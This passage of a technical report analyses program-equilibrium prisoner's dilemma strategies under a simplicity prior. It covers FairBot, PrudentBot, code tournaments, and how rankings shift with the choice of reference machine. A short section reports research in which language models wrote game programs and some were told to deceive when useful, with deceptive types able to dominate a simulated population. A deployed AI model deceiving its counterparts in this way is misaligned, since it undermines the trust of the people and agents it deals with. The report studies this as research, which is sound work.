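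The designer still doesn't have to submit DefectBot, because p can tell FairBot and its inversion apart by reading them. A program that defects outright against the inverted program's text and otherwise runs PrudentBot scores 3 against the inversion and 2 against FairBot, and averages 1.992 overall. PrudentBot is a good core for a submission, but it needs a list of special cases, which can be long without penalty.

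### Chains of protectors

Another comment on the paper by Barasz and colleagues defines a series of programs in which level 0 is CooperateBot and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies the result. Level 1 acts like the protector. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and mutual defection follows at every higher level. FairBot reaches mutual cooperation at every level. PrudentBot therefore earns more on average than FairBot only if the prior gives CooperateBot more weight than all the higher levels combined.

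A program that can recognize the levels could earn more than either. Let t(N) be the weight of level N. Cooperating with level N lowers the program's expected payoff by t(N), but it also gets level N + 1 to cooperate, which raises the payoff by 2t(N + 1). The program therefore does best by cooperating with level N exactly when level N + 1 is more than half as likely as level N.

The best policy now depends heavily on how the prior encodes the levels. In the worked example, the protector takes five bits more than the program it protects. If every level adds another five bits, each is 1/32 as likely as the one before, and the best policy is to defect at every level, as PrudentBot does.

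But high levels can be written more briefly as one routine with a counter. If a counter value with k binary digits takes 2k − 1 bits, levels 4, 5, 6 and 7 are equally likely, and level 8 is a quarter as likely as level 7. The best policy then defects against levels 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, and cooperates with every other level above 0. With Kolmogorov complexity in place of this code, the levels to defect against would tend to be the memorable ones. A commenter guessed this and suggested a program that cooperates with levels between 5 and 1000 but defects at 1000, in case somebody had picked that number.

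Another program suggested in the comments defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with all the other levels. It gets 0 from level 1 and 2 from each higher level, while PrudentBot gets 1 from each level, including level 1. The suggested program therefore beats PrudentBot only if level 1 is less likely than all the higher levels together. With five bits per level, level 1 is about 31 times as likely as the higher levels combined, so PrudentBot wins easily.

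Oesterheld described to Filan a designer who randomizes between CooperateBot and a program that checks on it. The designer could also include programs higher up the same hierarchy. An opponent who reads a CooperateBot might then be inside a simulation run by a higher program, and so has a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to the simulating program. If the designer picks level N with probability ε(1 − ε)^N, each level is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below, and cooperating with all of them is best when ε is less than 1/2, which is also the threshold for the simulating program.

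Filan worries that this attitude forces a player to decide which things are agents, and gives a water bottle as an example. Oesterheld answers that the player has to form beliefs about whether anyone is simulating what the player does to the bottle. A simplicity prior provides such beliefs, though at five bits per level it assigns these simulations a low probability.

### Environments that run the agent's code

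The closest published relative of V(p) comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives rewards from an environment and learns how to get more. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, start from Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which averages an agent's total reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. They then allow the environment to simulate the agent. The score of an agent π is

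Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where μ runs over environments whose total reward always stays between −1 and 1, and V(μ, π) is the total reward that π gets in μ. The form is the same as that of V(p), with environments in place of counterparts.

In one of their examples, an agent walks through rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. The agent earns 1 for pushing the button and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the agent's action doesn't matter. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to see whether it would have pushed a button, then subtracts 1 if so and adds 1 if not. An agent that pushes every button averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never does averages +0.5. The button works like CooperateBot, and the empty rooms like the protector.

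Four standard learning algorithms did badly in this environment after 100,000 steps. Their average scores ranged from −0.498 for A2C, almost exactly the score for always pushing, to −0.242 for PPO. These algorithms learn from experience, and nothing they experience in an empty room reveals what the reward depends on. A program in a program game has an advantage because it can read the condition in the protector's code.

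Alexander and colleagues also prove that two agents can act identically in every situation they could reach and still get different scores, because the environment checks what an agent would do after an action it never takes. FairBot and PrudentBot are a milder example in the field without constant programs. They differ there in how they would treat CooperateBot, which neither can meet. For the complexity-weighted total, however, the proof only establishes a difference on some reference machine built to put nearly all the weight on a single environment, and Alexander and colleagues themselves call that machine unreasonable.

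Their definition requires an environment to respond in the same way to every program that computes the same agent. The environment can therefore depend on anything the agent would do, but not on which program computes the agent. Counterparts in a program game can also respond to differences in the code.

### Whether it pays to be simple

A counterpart that recognizes the exact text of X must contain a description of X, so its weight is roughly 2^(−K(X)) times a constant for the comparison code. The prior therefore gives more weight to counterparts that recognize short programs. This might seem to give the designer a reason to submit a simple program.

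Those counterparts include enemies as well as friends. A friend of X is a program that cooperates only with X, and an enemy of X is one that cooperates with everything except X. If the two are equally long, they have the same weight, so X gets as much from its friend as every other program gets from X's enemy. Since this holds for every X, every submission gets the same total R from friends and enemies, however simple it is. Simple programs gain if friends are a bit shorter than enemies, and lose if enemies are shorter.

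*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) contains a similar result for Legg and Hutter's measure. It pairs each agent with a mirror image that mistakes punishments for rewards, and shows that the measure treats the two symmetrically, given a suitable universal machine and encoding. The cancellation between friends and enemies also depends on the machine, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" must leave a program's length unchanged.

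Even then, only R cancels. Suppose that DefectBot has a friend and an enemy of 9 bits each in the worked example. DefectBot and PrudentBot each receive cooperation from one of them. But PrudentBot also cooperates with the enemy, because the enemy provably cooperates with PrudentBot and provably defects against DefectBot. The enemy would have cooperated anyway, so PrudentBot gains nothing by cooperating and loses 32 units. Its lead was only 17, so DefectBot moves ahead. Oesterheld told Filan that it would be nice to know how to check, for a given opponent, "could my defecting make the opponent defect?" A program that could check this would not cooperate needlessly with the enemy.

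Simplicity still has one advantage that nothing offsets, which is that a short program is more likely to meet its own copy. In the example, CliqueBot earns 2 from its copies and otherwise does as well as DefectBot, so it beats DefectBot by a margin equal to its own prior weight. PrudentBot beats DefectBot by f + p, so CliqueBot beats PrudentBot if it is more likely than FairBot and PrudentBot combined. In the example, CliqueBot would have to be at most 9 bits long. That is plausible when FairBot is 10 bits long, because comparing two texts takes less code than searching for proofs. It would be an odd result, since the prior would favour the program that research on robust cooperation was meant to replace.

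A designer choosing between two long programs can ignore their friends. The friends of a 100-bit program have a combined weight of about 10^(−30), up to the constant factor.

Filan describes a decision-theory equivalent of the enemy of X: someone who works out which decision theory you follow, then punches you if it is the wrong one and pays you $1 million otherwise. Most people would call this unfair. Oesterheld says the usual remedy is to require that outcomes depend on behaviour, though even that may not be enough. But a designer maximizing V(p) can't exclude unfair counterparts, because they have positive weight. The designer can at most hope that they balance out.

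DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that hostile recognition does not occur. They study programs with a default and an extra routine for renegotiating. If both programs have the routine, they work out what the two defaults would do, and if both accept the same improvement on that outcome, they play it. Two DefectBots with this routine could renegotiate to mutual cooperation. They prove that a player can add the routine without any expected loss if the player is certain that counterparts will not punish it, meaning that a counterpart that doesn't renegotiate must treat the extended program exactly as it would treat the default. Under a Solomonoff prior, no designer can be certain of this, because some short program cooperates with plain DefectBot and defects against any longer version. The routine is then worth adding only if the gains from counterparts that accept renegotiation, or otherwise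 favour the routine, outweigh the losses from those that punish it.

Simplicity could also help in a less hostile way, by making a program easier to understand. A comment on the announcement by Barasz and colleagues warned that a complicated bot is harder for the other bot to trust. If the counterpart searches through proofs in order of length and stops at some limit, it may fail to cooperate with a complicated program that would have cooperated in return. Someone suggested cooperating by default with very long programs when the search fails, but a defector could exploit that by padding its code. Another suggestion was for the designer, who has plenty of time, to find the proof once and write it at the top of the source code. A short proof helps even if the program is long, so a long program that comes with a proof of its own cooperation may be easier to trust than a short one that leaves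 the counterpart to search.

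## What tournaments of short programs show

The worked example assumed its code lengths and its list of counterparts. Contests between real programs offer a partial check. People wrote the entries to win or to amuse themselves, so the entries are not samples from a simplicity prior. However, one contest published enough code to reweight some of its entries by program length.

### The 240-character tournament

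In Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, contestants on a prediction-market site submitted JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Every program played a match against every other program and against itself. A match lasted between 1 and 100 games and used the payoffs from the first section. A program's score for the match was its average payoff per game. Before each game, a program received both source codes, the history of the match and a function for running arbitrary code.

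Of 62 entries, 42 competed. Eight of the others had syntax errors, and the organiser removed seven more for interfering with shared variables. Each program would have scored 84 points if all had cooperated and 42 if all had defected. The mean score was 59.5, and only the winner, with 85 points, scored more than 84. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first game and then copies the opponent's previous move, came tenth with 66. DefectBot scored 57, and CooperateBot came last with 42.

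The winning program works as follows:

1. It builds a working copy of the counterpart from its source code. It avoids the organiser's function for this because some entries could detect that function and behave differently.
2. It tells the copy that its opponent is tit-for-tat. If the copy also runs simulations, it simulates tit-for-tat and not the winner, so the chain of simulations ends.
3. It runs the copy three times: on the match so far, then as if the winner had defected once more, then as if it had defected twice more.
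4. If the copy cooperates, then defects, then defects again, the winner plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defects, except against itself.

CooperateBot keeps cooperating after the imagined defections, so the winner defects against it and gets 3. Tit-for-tat passes the test, as does grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. The second imagined defection identifies programs that forgive too soon, such as an entry that repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if not. That entry retaliates once and then returns to cooperating, so the winner defects against it throughout.

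This is close to PrudentBot's policy, but uses simulated histories instead of proofs. Oesterheld wanted a way to check whether defecting could make the opponent defect, and this is a practical version of that check.

In the winner's simulation, the counterpart is given tit-for-tat's code instead of the winner's, so the simulation can be wrong about programs that react to their opponent's text. One entry cooperated with any code containing the characters "r = 1". In the simulation this entry defected, so the winner defected against it. But the winner's last instruction contains "r = 1", so the entry actually cooperated and the winner got 3. The other assignments in the winner's code omit the spaces around the equals sign, so its author probably included them here on purpose.

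### Entries written to help another entry

Some contestants wrote programs that cooperated only with particular entry numbers. Four of these helped the winner. Three came from one contestant, who had made no arrangement with the winner's author but reasoned that the easiest way to profit was to pick a strong program, improve its chances and bet on it. The runner-up had two helpers, both from its own author, and the third-place program had none.

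A helper that defects against everyone else can add up to 2 points to the score of the program it favours, the difference between 3 and 1. Four helpers could account for 8 of the winner's 85 points, and without them it might have scored below the 84 points it would have earned if every program had cooperated. The winner's author analysed 100 reruns and found that helpers accounted for most of the gap between the leading programs, but that removing those points did not change the order of the top five.

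The helpers are "friends" in the sense of the previous section. There, a symmetric prior balanced friends with enemies, but nothing in the contest enforced such a balance. The closest thing to an enemy was a program that shut down the whole tournament when it detected it was in a simulation, and one entry was out of the contest because it simulated that program.

### A one-shot tournament led by random programs

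An earlier tournament, held on LessWrong in 2013, had 21 entries written in Scheme. Each pair played a single game, and each program had ten seconds to read the other's code and answer. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored their opponents' code and acted randomly. The winner was biased towards defection, and the other two flipped a fair coin. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites this result as evidence that attempts to analyse code failed badly.

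Programs that randomize are hard to predict by simulation, because the simulation uses one coin flip and the real game uses another. A counterpart may cooperate because the program cooperated in the simulation, only for the program to defect in the real game.

Luck also played a large part. The three CooperateBots, which always cooperate, scored 24, 26 and 28 against almost the same opponents. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third with an average of 35.0, and the two fair-coin programs fell to 32.5 and 32.0. The new winner, with 37.1, cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else. Its author hoped to fool programs that tested how it treated a CooperateBot. The runner-up, with 36.2, was meant to mimic its counterpart but had defected in every game of the original tournament.

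The two events differ mainly because Manifold's programs could meet up to 100 times. A program could present its counterpart with an invented history and check whether it retaliated, and cooperating could lead the counterpart to cooperate in later games. A single game has no history to invent. A program can still test how its counterpart would treat some third program, but the counterpart's author can prepare for that test, as happened with the program that led the reruns. Longer matches also averaged out much of the luck.

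A 2014 successor to the LessWrong tournament had matches of 100 rounds and a built-in command for simulating opponents. Programs that looked ahead and cooperated when defection would be punished did well there.

### Reweighting the field by length

A cap of 240 characters excludes longer programs but does not favour shorter ones. The winner used all 240 and had the same weight in the field as DefectBot, the six-character program "r = 0;". The organiser had added DefectBot, CooperateBot and tit-for-tat to start the contest, so their presence is little evidence of how often short programs would turn up by chance.

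The following reweighting is an original calculation covering 15 of the 42 valid programs, namely the winner and the 14 with the lowest entry numbers. Their code determines how each pair would play, and the averages assume that every match length from 1 to 100 is equally likely. One column weights all 15 counterparts equally. The other halves a counterpart's weight for every extra character, which is a mild penalty because a text file normally uses eight bits per character.

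One program in the table chooses its strategy mostly by its opponent's entry number. It cooperates with tit-for-tat, defects against the other entries numbered below 14, and plays grim trigger against the rest.

| Program | Tournament score | Average, equal weights | Average, weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 85.5 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Lookup program | 74.9 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Grim trigger | 68.3 | 1.78 | 1.47 |
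| Tit-for-tat | 66.2 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

When the programs in the smaller field are weighted equally, their ranking is nearly the same as in the tournament. DefectBot scores almost as high as the winner if shorter programs get more weight, because both it and the winner get the same payoffs against CooperateBot and DefectBot. Those two programs have six characters each and the next shortest has 17, so together they hold more than 99.9% of the weight.

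The winner still leads DefectBot by about 0.0005 because the 17-character program cooperates with any code longer than 15 characters, and DefectBot's code is too short. Another contestant entered a DefectBot with an idle instruction added, which scored 61 in the tournament, 4 points more than the plain version. The 17-character program accounts for half of that difference.

The worked example showed the same pattern, with PrudentBot leading DefectBot by 0.008. Tit-for-tat overtakes DefectBot only if the length penalty is so mild that it takes about 22 extra characters to halve a program's weight. These lengths are for JavaScript source text, and the Kolmogorov complexities could be quite different.

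A prior over all texts would also include a huge number of broken programs. Even among the 54 entries that started Manifold's tournament, eight failed on syntax, and random strings would do far worse. The way a tournament scores these failures can affect the ranking. The LessWrong tournament scored the opponent of a failed program as if that program had defected, so the opponent got fewer points for cooperating than for defecting. In the rules for a sequel with a 300-character limit, Manifold gave the opponent 3 points whatever it did. Under that rule, programs that always fail add the same amount to every working submission's average, so they don't affect the ranking.

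### Every strategy up to a given size

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original code and confirmed that tit-for-tat won the second one. It also won many versions with one to four new entrants. But it did not win when the field included all of the more than 250 strategies in their software library, and the best of the original entries came only 16th. They conclude that the original field suited tit-for-tat unusually well.

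Wolfram had long distrusted Axelrod's result for this reason, and in *Games between Programs* (2026) he tested all small automata instead. These machines see only the opponent's past moves, not its code. Among the 22 distinct machines with two states, grim trigger has the highest long-run average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat ranks much lower.

Wolfram counts each behaviour once, however many machines produce it, whereas a prior over descriptions would count every machine. Of the 64 possible two-state machines, 20 always cooperate and 20 always defect. If all 64 have the same weight, always defecting averages 2.00 in the long run with the payoffs used here, and grim trigger averages only 1.75. Grim trigger does better than always defecting if each behaviour is counted once.

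In *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kretz (2011) also ran tournaments of complete classes of strategies, defined by how many past moves they remember. The eight strategies in the smallest class remember only the opponent's last move. Each is described by three bits, so weighting them equally is the same as weighting them by length. When all eight played, always defecting earned the most under all 17 sets of payoffs tested. Grim trigger is not in this class, because it has to remember earlier defections.

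Kretz then repeatedly removed every strategy with a below-average score. With the payoffs used here, tit-for-tat won if strategies also played themselves, and always defecting won if they didn't. Including self-play matters a lot when there are only eight strategies.

Wolfram's results also show that a designer can score higher with a longer program. On Wolfram's scale, which differs from the one used here, higher scores are better. Against the two-state machines, the best average is −0.87 for a two-state machine, −0.80 for three states and −0.77 for four. A ten-state machine found by trial and error reached −0.73. In a simpler matching game, another ten-state machine beat every two-state opponent by using different parts of itself against different opponents. This resembles the list of special cases that improved PrudentBot in the previous section.

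### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the entries and read the opponents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness, which had also caused problems for the LessWrong entries.

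Copies of one model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, both sides wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs received each other's code, but they used it most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. The models could study the opponent between stages, so it was less necessary for their programs to do so during play.

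Some models were told to avoid deception, others to deceive when useful, and others only to maximize their payoff. In a simulation of the Prisoner's Dilemma where successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over the population and remain stable. Which one does depends on the starting mix, so we can't get the missing weights from this experiment either.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further in tailoring programs to a known opponent. Its model repeatedly rewrites a program as a best reply to the opponent's current code, guided by payoffs and software tests. It solved several coordination games and a foraging task. A designer facing an unknown counterpart would need a similar method that improves the average payoff over many opponents.

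Glass uses strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. Nine of these short texts play a game in which one side either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Every strategy plays both roles against every other and itself. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both texts and decides what the strategy dividing the sum would do. Mirror, which splits only with strategies that would split with it, came first. The strategy that always splits came eighth, and the one that always keeps everything came ninth.

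In Glass's game, a share gives the recipient about five times what the giver loses, compared with twice in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Scoring the same decisions with the formula V(p) = 1 − G + 2R changes the winner. Cooperation coalition, which does not share with defectors or with strategies that are generous to them, moves from second place to first with 2.22, and Mirror drops to third with 1.89. The coalition gains by not sharing with four strategies that share with it anyway. Always sharing falls to last place with 1.11.

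Chivalry, which placed third in Glass's original ranking, treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer. This is the protector program stated in plain English. Glass shows that exploiting unconditional sharers is worthwhile only if the ratio of sharers to protectors exceeds the ratio of benefit to cost. When benefit is twice cost, this is the previous section's rule, c > 2j. Glass's field has one of each, so exploitation isn't worthwhile there, but it was in the worked example, where CooperateBot was 32 times as likely as the protector.

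## How the answer changes with the reference machine

The tournament reweighting measured program length in JavaScript characters, and the worked example used assumed code lengths. On another reference machine, the same programs have different lengths and so different weights. A standard theorem limits how much the lengths can change, but the limit is too loose to help a designer choose which program to submit.

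### The invariance theorem

Suppose a string has a short description on machine V and we want one for machine U. We can write an interpreter for V that runs on U and put it in front of the description. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string. This also works with real files. Justine (2022) suggests compressing a file into a program for a tiny language and attaching a 383-byte interpreter so that the archive can unpack itself.

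The same trick works in the other direction, so there is a constant b such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b.

The invariance theorem requires machines that can run each other's programs with a fixed number of extra bits, b. Since every extra bit halves a program's weight, switching between such machines multiplies or divides each weight by at most 2^b. Bédard gives an example of a universal machine that doesn't meet this requirement, because its programs must be written in unary notation.

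As with dominance, a fixed factor does little harm when predicting a long sequence. When the Solomonoff prior predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine therefore adds only a constant to this limit. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the machine matters only for short sequences. For any continuation of a short sequence, some machine predicts it.

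A designer who chooses before seeing any data has no such protection. Even for prediction, *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that invariance is much weaker than the claim that two of these priors make the same predictions.

### How big a lead has to be

Suppose program p has a higher average payoff than program p′ on machine U, though p′ does better against some counterparts. The gains are the sum of the payoff differences, each multiplied by the counterpart's weight, over the counterparts against which p does better. The losses are the same sum, with differences counted as positive, over those against which p′ does better. The gains exceed the losses because p has the higher average.

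The worst new machine for p divides every weight behind the gains by 2^b and multiplies every weight behind the losses by 2^b. So p is certain to stay ahead if

gains > 2^(2b) · losses.

If the lead is smaller than this, the invariance theorem can't rule out a reversal. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same factor, written 4^c, as the maximum change in a single probability after normalization, because the weight can change by a factor of 2^b in one direction while the total changes by the same factor in the other.

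This is a worst case, and a large b does not by itself change the rankings. A ranking can change only if some programs get longer or shorter relative to others. If a machine required the same 100-bit header on every program, for example, b would be 100, but every ranking would stay the same.

### Shifting the worked example

The next table is an original calculation based on the weights in the worked example. It shows the average payoffs on machines that shorten the three responsive programs (the protector, FairBot and PrudentBot) by the same number of bits and don't change the length of the two constant programs.

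| Bits taken off the responsive programs | PrudentBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.985 | 1.977 | 1.512 |
| 4 | 1.819 | 1.723 | 1.638 |
| 5 | 1.717 | 1.566 | 1.717 |
| 6 | 1.605 | 1.395 | 1.802 |

DefectBot beats FairBot only while CooperateBot, with a weight of 1,024 units, outweighs the responsive programs, which start with a combined weight of 49. The two weights become equal on a reference machine that makes each responsive program about 4.4 bits shorter. PrudentBot beats FairBot while CooperateBot outweighs the protector, which starts at 32 units, so PrudentBot and FairBot tie when the reduction is exactly 5 bits. A submission that can recognize the protector's text should start cooperating with CooperateBot a little earlier, once the reduction passes 4 bits.

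An ordinary reference machine could change the answer. All three responsive programs search for proofs, so a language with a shorter command for proof search would give all of them more prior weight.

An invariance constant of 3 is enough for the last row, because CooperateBot can become 3 bits longer while the protector becomes 3 bits shorter. The safety margin gives the largest whole number b at which each ranking is certain to hold:

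| Ranking | Gains | Losses | Largest safe b |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot above DefectBot | 17 | 0 | Any |
| PrudentBot above FairBot | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| DefectBot above FairBot | 1,024 | 49 | 2 |
| DefectBot above PrudentBot, with the inverted FairBot added | 32 | 17 | 0 |

The first ranking holds on every machine because PrudentBot scores at least as well as DefectBot against each of the five counterparts. DefectBot scores higher against the inverted FairBot, and adding that counterpart puts DefectBot ahead. This new ranking is sensitive to the choice of machine. On a machine where FairBot alone is one bit shorter, PrudentBot leads again by 33 units to 32.

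### Constants between real languages

Most theorems about Kolmogorov complexity leave the additive constant unspecified. Chaitin proposed working with particular machines and actual numbers instead. In *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT*, Stay found only two explicit universal self-delimiting machines in the literature, both Chaitin's, and added several smaller ones.

A small change in syntax can noticeably change a program's length. One of Chaitin's machines runs a version of LISP. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, a short program that decodes strings with doubled bits takes 20 characters, or 140 bits. In an alternative version of the text, it takes 24 characters, or 168 bits, because each of its two function calls needs an extra pair of parentheses. Each pair adds 14 bits, about three times the shift that reversed the rankings above. This change wouldn't lengthen CooperateBot,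 which doesn't need to call any functions, but it would probably lengthen a program that searches through proofs.

Differences between unrelated languages can be much larger. Binary lambda calculus is a minimal language that Tromp designed for this kind of measurement. Tromp's interpreter for it, on the site of the IOCCC, a contest for obfuscated C programs, takes 650 bytes of C, or 5,200 bits. Justine describes another interpreter for the same language that takes 383 bytes, or 3,064 bits. If b is 3,064, the gains would have to be more than 2^6,128 times the losses.

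These figures are upper limits, since a shorter interpreter may exist and most programs may not need one. For example, the smallest of these interpreters for binary lambda calculus takes 170 bits when written in binary lambda calculus, although the true constant between a language and itself is zero. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, but the worked example can tolerate a constant of only 2.

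### A machine that favours any program you like

Some reference machines change the answer completely. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. A rigged machine prints this string when its input is 0, and when the input starts with 1, it passes the rest to the ordinary machine. The rigged machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability above 1/2.

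The same trick can make any program X the best submission, provided X always halts. This version is an original construction. Let F be the program that cooperates only with X's exact text. The rigged machine prints F's source code when it reads 0, behaves like the ordinary machine after reading 111, and runs forever on any other input.

The friend has a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary machine's outputs have a total weight of at most 1/8. X earns at least 1 more against its friend than any other program does, which puts it ahead by at least 1/2 in expected payoff. Against each of the other counterparts, any two programs' payoffs differ by at most 3, so a rival can make up at most 3/8. So for any choice of X, X is the unique best submission.

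CooperateBot came last of the five submissions in the worked example, but on this machine, with its friend added to the field, it averages 1.97 and PrudentBot averages 1.03. The two machines aren't very different. If the friend takes 9 bits on the ordinary machine, as DefectBot's friend did earlier, description lengths on the two machines differ by 8 bits for the friend and 3 bits for every other string, so a constant of 8 bits is enough to make unconditional cooperation the best choice.

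### What this does to learning agents

Leike and Hutter prove similar results for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI interacts with an unknown environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior over all computable environments. The choice of reference machine still matters even though AIXI, unlike the designer, keeps receiving data.

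A dogmatic prior is built around a computable policy, meaning a rule for picking actions, and any such policy will do. The prior gives half its weight to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The ordinary mixture of environments gets a small weight of ε/2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a departure has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI therefore follows the policy whenever it expects a reward of more than ε from doing so. With ε at 0.01, it would accept an expected reward of 0.02 and never find out that another action gave 1. Nothing it observes can correct its belief about departures, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until it departs from the policy.

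If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a reference machine on which it is the only optimal one. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has the same weakness. An AIXI agent built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure's weights come from another machine, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, for any policy and any rival, there is a "buddy" environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival. In a program game, a program's friends likewise reward it and punish its rival.

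Another of their machines makes AIXI indifferent between all policies over a fixed lifetime. It reads one random bit for each step and uses the bits to scramble the agent's actions, so the actions have no effect on the expected rewards. A similar construction for program games, also original to this report, needs only one such bit. The machine reads the bit and then produces source code as the ordinary machine would. If the bit is 1, it wraps that code in an instruction to do the opposite. Suppose that all counterparts answer, and weight each one by the probability that coin flips produce it. Every submission then receives cooperation from exactly half the total weight, so DefectBot is best, as it was when every behaviour had the same weight. The machine's definition doesn't refer to any particular program, and the machine can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit.

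AIXI's trouble comes from exploring too little, and Leike and Hutter say that extra exploration can help. A designer who submits one program for one game doesn't have that option. A very short horizon can also protect an agent. If AIXI maximizes only its next reward, it succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats about the future don't affect it.

### When a wrong self-model stops an agent from learning

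Meulemans and colleagues use a similar prior to construct a failure case for agents that plan a fixed number of steps, k, and rely on a prediction of their own behaviour after that. They prove that, for any k, there are an environment and a universal machine for which such an agent never converges to a best response to its own beliefs (Theorem 5.33).

The environment has two actions, up and down. Playing up pays a reward R at every step, provided the agent has never played down. Playing down pays nothing for k steps and then 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps doing it. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, and R lies between γ^(k+1) and γ^k. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, for example, R could be 0.85. Playing down forever is worth 0.9 per step on the paper's scale, and playing up forever is worth 0.85, so the agent should play down.

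But the agent expects to go back to playing up after its one planned step. By then it would have forfeited R, so trying down looks worthless. The agent therefore plays up at every step, which confirms its prediction that it will play up.

The reference machine supplies this self-model. It assigns the codes 0, 10, 110 and so on to differently worded copies of one program, which contains both the true environment and a policy of always playing up. The first ten copies already take more than 99.9% of the prior. The agent is therefore almost certain of the correct environment from the start, but it still does badly because of its beliefs about its own later actions. The case k = 1 is a counterexample to a 2023 conjecture by Catt and colleagues that no reasonable class of hypotheses would cause this problem. Agents whose planning horizon keeps growing do converge.

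The theorem is about repeated decisions, so it doesn't apply directly to a designer who makes one choice. But it weakens the hope that data will eventually correct for a bad reference machine, because an agent's actions determine which data it gets.

### Restricting the choice to natural machines

All these machines look contrived, and an obvious response is to exclude them. Leike and Hutter consider a rule that an acceptable machine and some standard machine must each be able to run the other's programs with a short interpreter. This excludes a machine rigged for a million-bit string but is less effective against simple dogmas. With ε at 1/1,000, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard one, and the number needed in the other direction depends on how complex the enforced policy is. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds an example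 of a bad machine that can run the good one with no extra bits.

In the worked example, the rule would have to require agreement to within 2 bits, and even Chaitin's two versions of LISP don't agree that closely. The rule also needs somebody to choose the standard machine, so it doesn't solve the original problem of which machine to use.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes to settle this by having everyone adopt one "Schelling point" machine, an obvious choice that people can converge on, and use their favourite languages through interpreters. In a program game, the language that the rules require for submissions is a good candidate. JavaScript was not designed to favour the friend of any particular program, so using it would exclude the worst cases. It would also give a definite answer, probably one dominated by very short programs. But an agreed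 machine isn't necessarily accurate, since the people who write counterparts don't choose them by length. Two designers also may not settle on the same machine.

Another view is that the reference machine should reflect what the designer knows. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) reports that Solomonoff found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting existing knowledge in front of the data, so that the sequence is already long when prediction starts.

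A designer could use an archive of programs from earlier games. Suppose two reference machines give odds between two theories of where counterparts come from, and those odds differ by a factor of 2^28, or 28 bits. If each archived program is twice as likely under the true theory as under the other, 28 programs cancel the difference. A difference of 5,200 bits would need 5,200 programs. Using an archive seems to be the most promising reply to the problem of dependence on the reference machine, but it works by replacing the simplicity prior with evidence about actual counterparts.

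### Averaging over machines

A designer who can't choose one machine might give each a probability and average the resulting priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging over all universal machines produces the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. The designer then has to choose the probabilities instead of a machine.

Müller tried to derive those weights from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The rigged machine needs one extra bit to act like the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to act like the rigged one. A machine fed random bits would imitate one universal machine after another, and the share of time it spent on each could serve as that machine's weight. The rigged machine would get very little weight.

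These shares don't exist when the process includes all universal machines. Müller constructs an endless sequence of machines, each more likely than the last to imitate the next. A process that starts on this sequence has at least a 28% chance of never leaving it. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but the choice of set is then arbitrary.

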